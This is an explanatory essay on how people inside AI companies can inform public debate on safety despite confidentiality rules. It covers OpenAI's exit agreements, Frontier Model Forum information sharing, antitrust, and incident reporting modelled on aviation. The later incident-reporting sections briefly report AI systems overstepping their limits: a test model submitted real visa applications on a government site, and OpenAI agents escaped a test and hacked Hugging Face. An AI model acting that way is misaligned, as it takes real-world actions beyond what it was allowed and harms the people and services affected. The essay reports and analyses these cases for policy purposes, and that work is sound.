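# How people who build AI can inform public debate on its safety without breaking confidentiality

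## Why people who build AI often cannot say what they know

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers test a model before the public can use it, keep some models in-house, and hold the records of what went wrong. The engineers, researchers and security staff who do this work are the practitioners, or insiders. They have usually signed contracts that forbid them to tell outsiders about it. Legislators, journalists and voters, meanwhile, have to judge how dangerous the technology is.

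Many people inside and outside AI companies complain that those who see unreleased models, internal tests and incidents must keep quiet, so public debate rests on what outsiders can piece together from product launches, company statements and leaks. A Google DeepMind employee told the Washington Post, about speaking out, that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the research group LawAI, argue that the only people able to identify a model's risks will often be those who helped make it.

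The complaint holds only if three claims are true. Insiders must know something important that outsiders could not find out by other means. Their silence must result from the restraints on them, rather than from reticence or having nothing to report. And hearing what they know must change what the public thinks. None of these claims is obvious, and a person could accept any one and doubt the others.

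### What holds people back

Trade-secret law applies even if nobody has signed a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Training methods plainly qualify, and so do a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Internal test results may qualify too. The owner can sue a person who discloses a trade secret, and deliberate theft can be a crime. Because the law requires reasonable measures, a company that lets its staff talk freely risks losing the protection, so its lawyers have a reason to forbid staff from discussing even things that do not need to be secret.

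A confidentiality agreement covers more than trade secrets. It is a contract that forbids a person to reveal an organisation's non-public information, even if that information is worth nothing to a rival. The fact that a team spent four days on a test is probably not a trade secret, but it is almost certainly confidential. A former employee who breaks the agreement risks being sued, and a current employee risks being fired. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, alleging that they had broken its rules on sensitive information by sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). When Nolan wrote, outsiders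 did not know exactly what the researchers had allegedly shared, or with whom, so they had little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism that draws only on public facts. Under publication review, the organisation checks a paper, talk or blog post before release and can change, delay or stop it.

Informal pressures also discourage people who build AI from speaking. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, a group that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, ranked what holds back criticism of AI companies in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. She put confidentiality agreements first. The companies' informal power was second, and she said it ranged from being a little less keen to collaborate to making life harder for a critic's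 colleagues. Last was many researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Barnes could not recall ever worrying about financial penalties for criticism. The agreement she had signed probably still had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signed so that companies, which outside testers depend on for access, would keep trusting her with confidential information.

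This is one person's recollection, and Barnes had not realised that OpenAI might take back her shares. Other people did learn that it might, and money was clearly a factor for them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that since at least 2017 OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. In the main clauses, which the post reproduces, signatories promised not to disparage OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation, accepted unlimited liability for damages caused by a breach, and agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story in May 2024, wrote that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it" (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

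Much of the harm came from the secrecy clause, because an outsider who noticed that former OpenAI staff rarely criticised the company could reasonably have concluded that they had little to criticise. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and its list of former staff included people who by then worked on AI policy in government or on safety testing. Several of them replied that they had never signed, but nobody could have learned this from their silence alone.

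From 2019 OpenAI tied the agreement to equity, a share in the company that makes up much of its staff's compensation. Equity "vests" in stages, and employees in the industry regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already in the bank. The exit papers stated that leavers had to sign a general release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In practice some people got seven days, and OpenAI resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. When one leaver refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI told him he could keep his equity but would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of shares in a private company can turn them into cash. Companies often pay departing staff for a promise of silence, but OpenAI was unusual in offering people only what they had already earned.

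Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and declined to sign the exit papers, though he believed this would cost him millions of dollars, TIME reported that June. Vox published its first story on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Within the week Vox published documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman had signed company documents containing the clawback terms, and other senior executives had signed the exit papers, according to Gizmodo's summary, *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

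On 23 May OpenAI reversed course and wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them.

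At the start of June only five people had publicly confirmed their release, and the LessWrong post suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Piper disagreed. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the reversal had since told her they were free, and she had heard from nobody who was not. Her evidence is better, because people have many reasons not to announce their release. One such reason came up in the same discussion. A former employee had received a letter lifting the non-disparagement clause and wanted to say so in public, then noticed that the secrecy clause still applied and had to ask the company in writing for permission to mention that the agreement had ever existed.

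OpenAI's reversal left its confidentiality agreements in place. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, told TIME that the leading companies defined confidential information so broadly that speaking was risky even without a ban on criticism. Both had just joined eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Few revelations followed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found a single specific allegation in Kokotajlo's newspaper interview. He said some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories' contracts stopped them from saying more, as the letter suggested, or whether they had little more to say.

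Non-disparagement clauses still exist. In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees in London were pressing Google to remove contract terms that bar some of them from criticising the company even after they leave, according to a Washington Post report relayed in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google says it does not enforce the terms against former staff. It has begun to leave them out of new contracts but has not updated the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee replied that a clause nobody can enforce must be there to intimidate people. Bullock and Arnold similarly argue that the threat of a lawsuit can deter a person even if the lawsuit would fail, because somebody still has to pay to fight it.

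### Good reasons for secrecy

Some of what insiders know ought to stay secret. Records of an incident may contain users' private conversations. A description of a company's internal systems helps attackers break into them, and some of the material in the October 2026 dispute concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. If testers find a way to talk a model out of its safeguards, publishing the exact wording would show others how to do it. Bullock and Arnold, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, concede that a law drawn too broadly would let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a rival.

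Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, criticized the 2024 letter in a post that TIME quotes. He wrote that safety staff can do their work only if colleagues trust them to "keep their confidences", and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". Engineers who expect mistakes to reach the newspapers may stop telling the safety team about them. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the company acts on what its safety team hears.

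These are all reasons to keep particular details confidential. They do very little to justify non-disparagement agreements, which add to confidentiality only where the critic relies on facts that are already public. They also leave much that people could say without revealing those details. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the sentence "testers got past the safeguards in an afternoon", but might learn a lot from the transcript of that afternoon. Publishing the sentence without the transcript would remove much of the conflict, but readers would need the transcript, or something like it, to know whether the sentence is true.

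### Five channels and five questions

People have proposed, and partly built, five ways around this difficulty. Competing companies can tell one another about incidents and test findings under agreed rules, through an information-sharing consortium. Practitioners or companies can send confidential incident reports to an organisation that removes the identifying details and publishes the lessons. Outside reviewers can examine the secret material and report their conclusions to the public. Companies can publish what they know, or let their staff publish it after the company approves the text. Employees can speak for themselves, to an authority or to the public, with or without permission.

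Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who can put information in? If only companies can, the public will see the cases that companies choose to report, and these may differ systematically from the cases that exist. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.
2. What does somebody strip out on the way? Names, dates and technical details may go for good reasons, and the point of the story may go with them.
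3. Who approves the release? An organisation that can veto a text has some influence over it even if it never uses the veto, because writers anticipate.
4. Who can check the result against the underlying records?
5. Who hears it? A warning that reaches the security teams of other companies may prevent harm without informing a single voter.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer plans ten days of tests to find out whether its new model can help someone break into computer networks. On the fourth day, managers stop the tests because the launch date has been moved up. The tests have found nothing alarming so far. The company then publishes a safety report which truthfully states that it tested the model for this ability and found no serious risk. An engineer on the testing team knows that the last six days of tests were skipped, but she doesn't know what they would have shown.

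The tasks in the test may well be trade secrets, and both the plan and the decision to stop are confidential. If she drafts a blog post, the company's reviewers will probably take out the sentence about the six days. If she resigns and calls the published report careless, a non-disparagement clause would cover that, even if she relies only on the report. She can sell her shares only when the company holds a sale. She also likes the manager who stopped the test, and may want a reference from him.

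Probably no one has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold consider a more serious hypothetical, in which a company finds that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with flimsy safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. Even in that case, they call the illegality "highly uncertain".

| Channel | What the public could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing between companies | Nothing directly; perhaps, much later, that developers have agreed on a minimum length for such tests | That anyone cut a test short |
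| Confidential incident report | That an unnamed developer stopped a safety test early to meet a launch date | Which developer, and which model |
| Outside reviewers | That this company completed four of ten planned days, and whether the reviewers still accept its conclusion | The test tasks and the internal messages |
| Company-approved publication | That testing took four days, if the company agrees to print the number | That the plan was ten days, and why managers stopped |
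| Direct speech by the engineer | The company, the model, the missing days and her account of the reason | Whether her account is right, until somebody confirms it |

These entries are close to the best that could be expected from each channel. In the example, nobody was harmed and no safeguard failed, so an incident-reporting scheme would accept the engineer's report only if its rules counted a shortened test as a near miss. Outside reviewers would notice the gap only if the company gave them the original test plan along with the results, or if they thought to ask the engineer.

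## The case for sharing in confidence between companies

Suppose a researcher at one AI company discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards. The same wording may well work on other companies' models. Thousands of people could exploit it, but perhaps only a few dozen could fix it, nearly all of them on the safety and security teams of a handful of rival firms. Those who favour confidential sharing want these people to get the details quickly, and nobody else to get them until the fix is in place. They argue that the public gains because the products get safer and the companies can later publish a summary they all accept.

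In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what would do most for AI security. They put trusted systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. The group was small, but the industry had already started building such a system.

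### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit launched in July 2023 and supported by the leading AI companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about three kinds of danger, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks, or openings for an attacker to plant corrupt examples in the training data. Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the agreement also covers information about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

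A company that receives such information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, it can test its own model for the same flaw or prepare for the same attack. On paper, at least, it can't use a rival's warning to build a more capable product.

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this material had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could come from a biologist or from somebody planning an attack. It planned to bring in frontier developers from outside its membership. The update gives no count of the flaws and describes no particular fix, so outsiders can't use it to check whether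 the models became safer.

In 2026 members also exchanged information about model copying. An outsider can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model to imitate its answers, which the industry calls adversarial distillation. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real safety concern, but the copy also competes with the original, so companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would tell rivals about something embarrassing.

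The Frontier Model Forum set out its thinking most fully in a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief uses "incident reporting" for a formal notice to a government authority after a specified event, usually because a law requires one. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, and every participant both gives and receives information. The Forum wants to keep the two separate because companies would warn rivals about flaws less often if doing so also created a duty to tell a regulator. It adds that near misses and other early warnings should generally be shared through the voluntary channel, because too many minor reports would make the serious ones harder to notice.

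The point about incentives is plausible. But the public can't see an early warning that is shared only through the voluntary channel, and near misses are often what outsiders would most like to know about.

The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know how quickly members are supposed to share information, who decides whether an item falls under one of the headings, or what happens to a company that takes information and gives none. The word "voluntary" suggests that no member has to share anything. Outsiders also don't know whether an individual employee can contribute information, though the parties to the agreement are companies.

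All three headings concern models and attackers, and none obviously covers a company's own conduct. The engineer with the shortened test has found no flaw in the model, no intruder and no dangerous ability, so her story probably wouldn't fit any of the headings, even read generously.

### What the Forum borrows from cybersecurity

The Forum's agreement closely resembles arrangements that banks, power companies and hospitals already use against hackers. In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive encouraging the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and the financial industry opened one the following year. A member that is attacked sends the centre the technical details. The centre can then remove the victim's name and warn the other members, so a bank learns which internet addresses an attack came from without learning which competitor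 it hit.

These centres, and security teams generally, use the Traffic Light Protocol, marking what they send with a colour that shows how far recipients may pass it on.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it |
| Amber | People who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients; a stricter version stops at the organisation |
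| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anybody |

The person who sends the information chooses the colour. The labels have no legal force of their own, and people respect them mainly because a team that leaks will soon stop receiving information. The sender can also describe one incident in two versions, with the full technical record marked amber and a short account marked clear. An "agreed summary" of an AI incident would work in much the same way.

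Companies still worried that sharing could get them into legal trouble, so the US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers technical signs of an attack and methods of defence. According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, the Act limits a company's liability for sharing this information, exempts the sharing from antitrust law, shields what the company gives the government from public-records requests and restricts how regulators can use it.

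Those protections are now temporary. The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress renewed it retroactively in a law President Trump signed on 3 February 2026, but only until the end of September 2026 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap now keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

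The 2025 lapse in the Act's protections suggests how much they matter. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports that, according to Denis Calderone, the technology chief of a security company, some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections were back. Calderone gave no figures and works in an industry that benefits from the Act, but his account fits how cautious lawyers would behave. Government auditors have found that companies shared less through the official system than its designers hoped.

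AI developers could rely on the Act for only part of what they want to share. It easily covers a hacker's attempt to steal a model, but probably not the discovery that a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because that doesn't involve an attack on a computer system. An article in Lawfare therefore proposes that Congress create an exemption for AI safety work based on the one for cybersecurity.

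### What nuclear power adds

The nuclear industry went much further than swapping warnings. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities concluded that one operator's accident could ruin all of them, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches crews at work, questions managers and reviews records. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and gives the rating to the utility's chief executive in private.

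The chief executives also meet every year and hear how one another's plants have done. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees credited much of INPO's influence to these meetings, where an executive with a badly run plant had to face people whose businesses his accident could destroy. The industry's mutual insurer adds financial pressure by taking the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

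At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO got results only after a public regulator stepped in. It had criticised the plant's management for years, to little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of how it ran the plant, and the owner's two most senior executives left within months. Until the NRC acted, people who lived near the plant had no way to know that its own industry was worried about it.

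They couldn't have obtained INPO's reports by asking the government, either. INPO gave the NRC its reports on safety incidents voluntarily, on condition that the agency did not pass them on. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, requested them in 1984 under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records but exempts confidential commercial information. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group. It held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority feared that publication would put future cooperation at risk. The dissenters preferred the older test, which required evidence that release was likely to do harm.

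That ruling matters for AI because frontier developers also volunteer much of what they tell the US government. The Supreme Court also read the exemption broadly in 2019, so a journalist who asked an agency for a developer's voluntary briefing would probably not get it. Companies are not certain of this, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on when agencies might have to release what they receive.

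### Does the public learn anything?

Defenders of this channel accept the criticism that voters learn almost nothing from it, but argue that voters need safe models more than they need details, and they cite nuclear power as evidence. The average American reactor had around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year two decades later. INPO operated throughout that period, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities stood to make money by keeping their reactors running, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid on the reactor vessel, which neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught.

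INPO never had to inform the public by itself, because the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every plant and publishes what they find. No federal agency has comparable powers over frontier developers, so the secrecy of the Forum's exchange leaves the public less informed than INPO's did.

Candour was also easier for the utilities. In the 1980s most of them held regional monopolies, so a plant manager in Ohio could admit a mistake to a colleague from Georgia without losing customers. AI companies sell to the same customers, and telling a rival that a new model has a dangerous ability may also reveal how good the model is and roughly when it will come out. The companies do share some risk, since a disaster at one might bring strict regulation on all. It is hard to say whether that is enough to make them as frank as INPO's members, and the Forum has announced nothing like INPO's inspections.

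Defenders can also point to the summaries. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale that grades jailbreaks by how much they add to what the user can do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares the scale to the scores that security teams give to software flaws. If companies published their scores, journalists could tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one, which they often can't do now. The scale alone doesn't show how many serious jailbreaks any company has found.

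Some of Meserole's testimony counts against the claim that private sharing eventually informs everyone else. In June 2026 he told the subcommittee that the newest models' skill at hacking had followed a steady trend for about two years and "should not have come as a surprise". He also said that policymakers had been relatively unaware of the trend. By then the Forum had been running for nearly three years, and the agreement for over a year. Much of his evidence for the trend came from published research, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Still, Congress was caught off guard even though the people who understood the trend best had a good channel for telling one another about it. Meserole concluded that governments and companies should strengthen the channels they have, and said new institutions would take longer and work less well.

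### Talks between rivals and competition law

Other critics worry about what competitors might agree to when they meet. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", deciding whether an agreement does competition more harm than good. Courts give safety little weight in that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence.

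Companies used to have official guidelines on working with competitors, but the antitrust agencies withdrew them in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has urged the agencies to issue new guidance specifically on AI safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of an investigation may discourage companies from testing jointly and sharing information even when doing so is plainly beneficial.

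On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a far more ambitious kind of cooperation in an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed, though Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

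Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several companies described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding the pace together. They accept that any company may slow down by its own choice, and that companies may lobby for regulation or ask for an exemption.

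The waiver request got little support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two antitrust agencies, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Speaking for himself, he worried that the two together would shield today's leaders from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later described the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

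In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers anonymously and gives no tally. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common position was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would still help. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that kept competitors out. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned that agencies have no expertise in weighing competition against safety and might soon have to weigh every other social goal as well. A third thought companies could meet safety concerns through a standard-setting organisation under current law. Several recommended a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a company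 in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

The experts' answers and the lawsuit both concern slowing down. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is much easier to defend, because it doesn't limit what any company produces or releases. The two antitrust agencies set a precedent in cybersecurity in 2014, a year before Congress passed its exemption, when they announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. The Forum's members have been sharing since 2025 without any exemption for AI, under rules that the Forum says comply with antitrust law. Guidance from the agencies would probably be enough to protect their current sharing.

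Common safety standards are the harder cases, and they are also among the few results of confidential sharing that the public could easily understand. Suppose the Forum's members agreed to run at least ten days of hacking tests before releasing any model. The engineer's managers could not then have stopped testing on day four without breaking their word to five other companies, and reporters could ask each company whether it had kept to the rule. But the rule would also delay launches by agreement between competitors, which is close to what the subscribers are suing over. The companies would be wise to ask for a business review letter first.

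## The case for confidential incident reports with public lessons

Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, companies share warnings with one another but mostly not with the public. Supporters of confidential incident reporting want the public to learn from incidents too. In such a system, an outside body receives the reports, promises never to reveal who sent them, and publishes what it learns from comparing them. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, sums up the rule in CircleID's *Safe for Whom* as "reports confidential, lessons public".

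The person who made a mistake usually knows the most about it and has the most to lose by describing it. Supporters of confidential reporting argue that without it, that person keeps quiet and somebody else repeats the mistake. They add that outsiders can usually learn the lesson without the person's name. Their standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for American aviation since 1976.

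### The near miss before TWA 514

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

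The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and handed it to NASA within a year. Pilots who have broken a rule have a reason not to tell the FAA, which can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA has no power to punish anyone for how they fly. The pilots' association AOPA describes NASA's role as a buffer between those who report safety lapses and those who police aviation, and says the system met with scepticism at first. The FAA still provides most of the money. According to NASA (2016), NASA pays for the director itself to keep the system independent.

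### What happens to a pilot's report

Accascina once filed a report after flying through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy Californian airport. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the message and he thought he had permission to enter. No harm resulted, but the same misunderstanding could have put another pilot in the path of an airliner.

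Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report hazards as well as events. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the reports are handled. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If it describes something that needs fixing soon, such as a misleading chart, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. The analysts choose which reports deserve full analysis, combine those about the same event, and sometimes phone the reporter with questions.

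NASA staff can telephone reporters because the system is confidential rather than anonymous. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and address. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter and deletes its own copy. Staff also remove the names of people and companies and what NASA (2017) calls "any other identifying information". NASA then puts the finished record into a database and destroys the original report, so it could not give a court the reporter's name if one later demanded it.

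The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed, and it can be worth a good deal. Under FAA policy, a pilot who broke a rule escapes a fine or a suspended licence on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
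- The pilot sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

Even then, the FAA can put the violation on record. A separate regulation bars the agency from using the report itself against the pilot, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Pilots often call these protections immunity, although they help only with small, honest mistakes and don't apply to a pilot who has crashed.

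Anybody can search the database online, and people do so more than 2,100 times a month. Since 1979, NASA has also published CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin of excerpts from reports and the lessons to draw from them. ASRS can't order changes, but its alerts get results. In 2023 Los Angeles airport responded to one by promising to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots in bad weather would not mistake disused pavement for part of the taxiway.

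The readers of these reports are mostly professionals. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA staff ran 58 special searches for the FAA and only 12 for the media. Journalists and passengers can also read the reports, but the lessons are mainly useful to people who fly, maintain or direct aircraft.

### What AI incident databases miss

The best-known public records of AI failures are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. All three are private projects that accept cases from anyone, filter them and publish the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for press reports of AI incidents and classifies them.

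Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call privately run incident databases a good first step but find that they often lack the information needed to prevent the next incident. Developers also have little involvement in them, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

Records that depend on outsiders have a selection bias. A case usually reaches the press because it has a victim, a lawsuit or an embarrassing screenshot. A fraud that uses a fake video of an executive will probably appear in these records, but a model that bypasses its restrictions during a company's own tests and does no damage will appear only if the company announces it.

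*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case of this kind, which Anthropic announced in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the government, but a newspaper reader in September would have had no way to know about the incident.

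Harmless incidents may teach more than harmful ones because there are so many more of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, a record of harms leaves out most of the evidence. Nobody knows whether it does, and the ratio depends heavily on how people define a near miss. A developer that runs millions of automated tests could easily produce more near misses than people have time to review.

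Wei and Heim also studied how nine American industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals, organise their reporting. They reduce the design of a scheme to seven choices:

1. its purpose
2. who reports, and to whom
3. whether it covers safety, security or violations of people's rights
4. whether it takes hazards and near misses or only actual harm
5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. who learns the reporter's name
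7. what the recipient does next

An incident reporting scheme can help people learn from mistakes or hold somebody responsible for them. Wei and Heim found few schemes that attempt both, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. In the industries they studied, voluntary reports for learning tend to work best when they go to an organization that cannot punish anybody, and regulators usually handle compulsory reports of serious harm.

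### One form for many recipients

Researchers outside the companies who find a flaw in a product already on sale often struggle to work out where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms ask for between seven and 53 pieces of information, and they differ on what counts as a reportable flaw. Only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

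In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write that jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so a conscientious researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more. Their solution, FLARE-AI, is a single open-source form. They released it as a demonstration in July 2026 after consulting 49 experts, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has six compulsory questions and adds others only where they apply. Reporters can stay anonymous, choose who receives the report, or download it and send it themselves.

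One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long arranged for companies to fix software flaws before the details become public. Its experts will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange to inform the affected developers, according to the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. At the July release, only a few organisations had agreed to take reports directly from FLARE-AI.

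FLARE-AI doesn't publish lessons itself, though it can send reports to some databases that do. It also suits outsiders, who have no employment contract to break, better than practitioners. An engineer who reports a flaw in an unreleased model could break her contract even if she leaves her name off the form.

### The draft SAFE exchange

The closest thing to an ASRS for AI companies is still a proposal. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, asked for comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE was drafted by people from Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more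 than 120 organisations.

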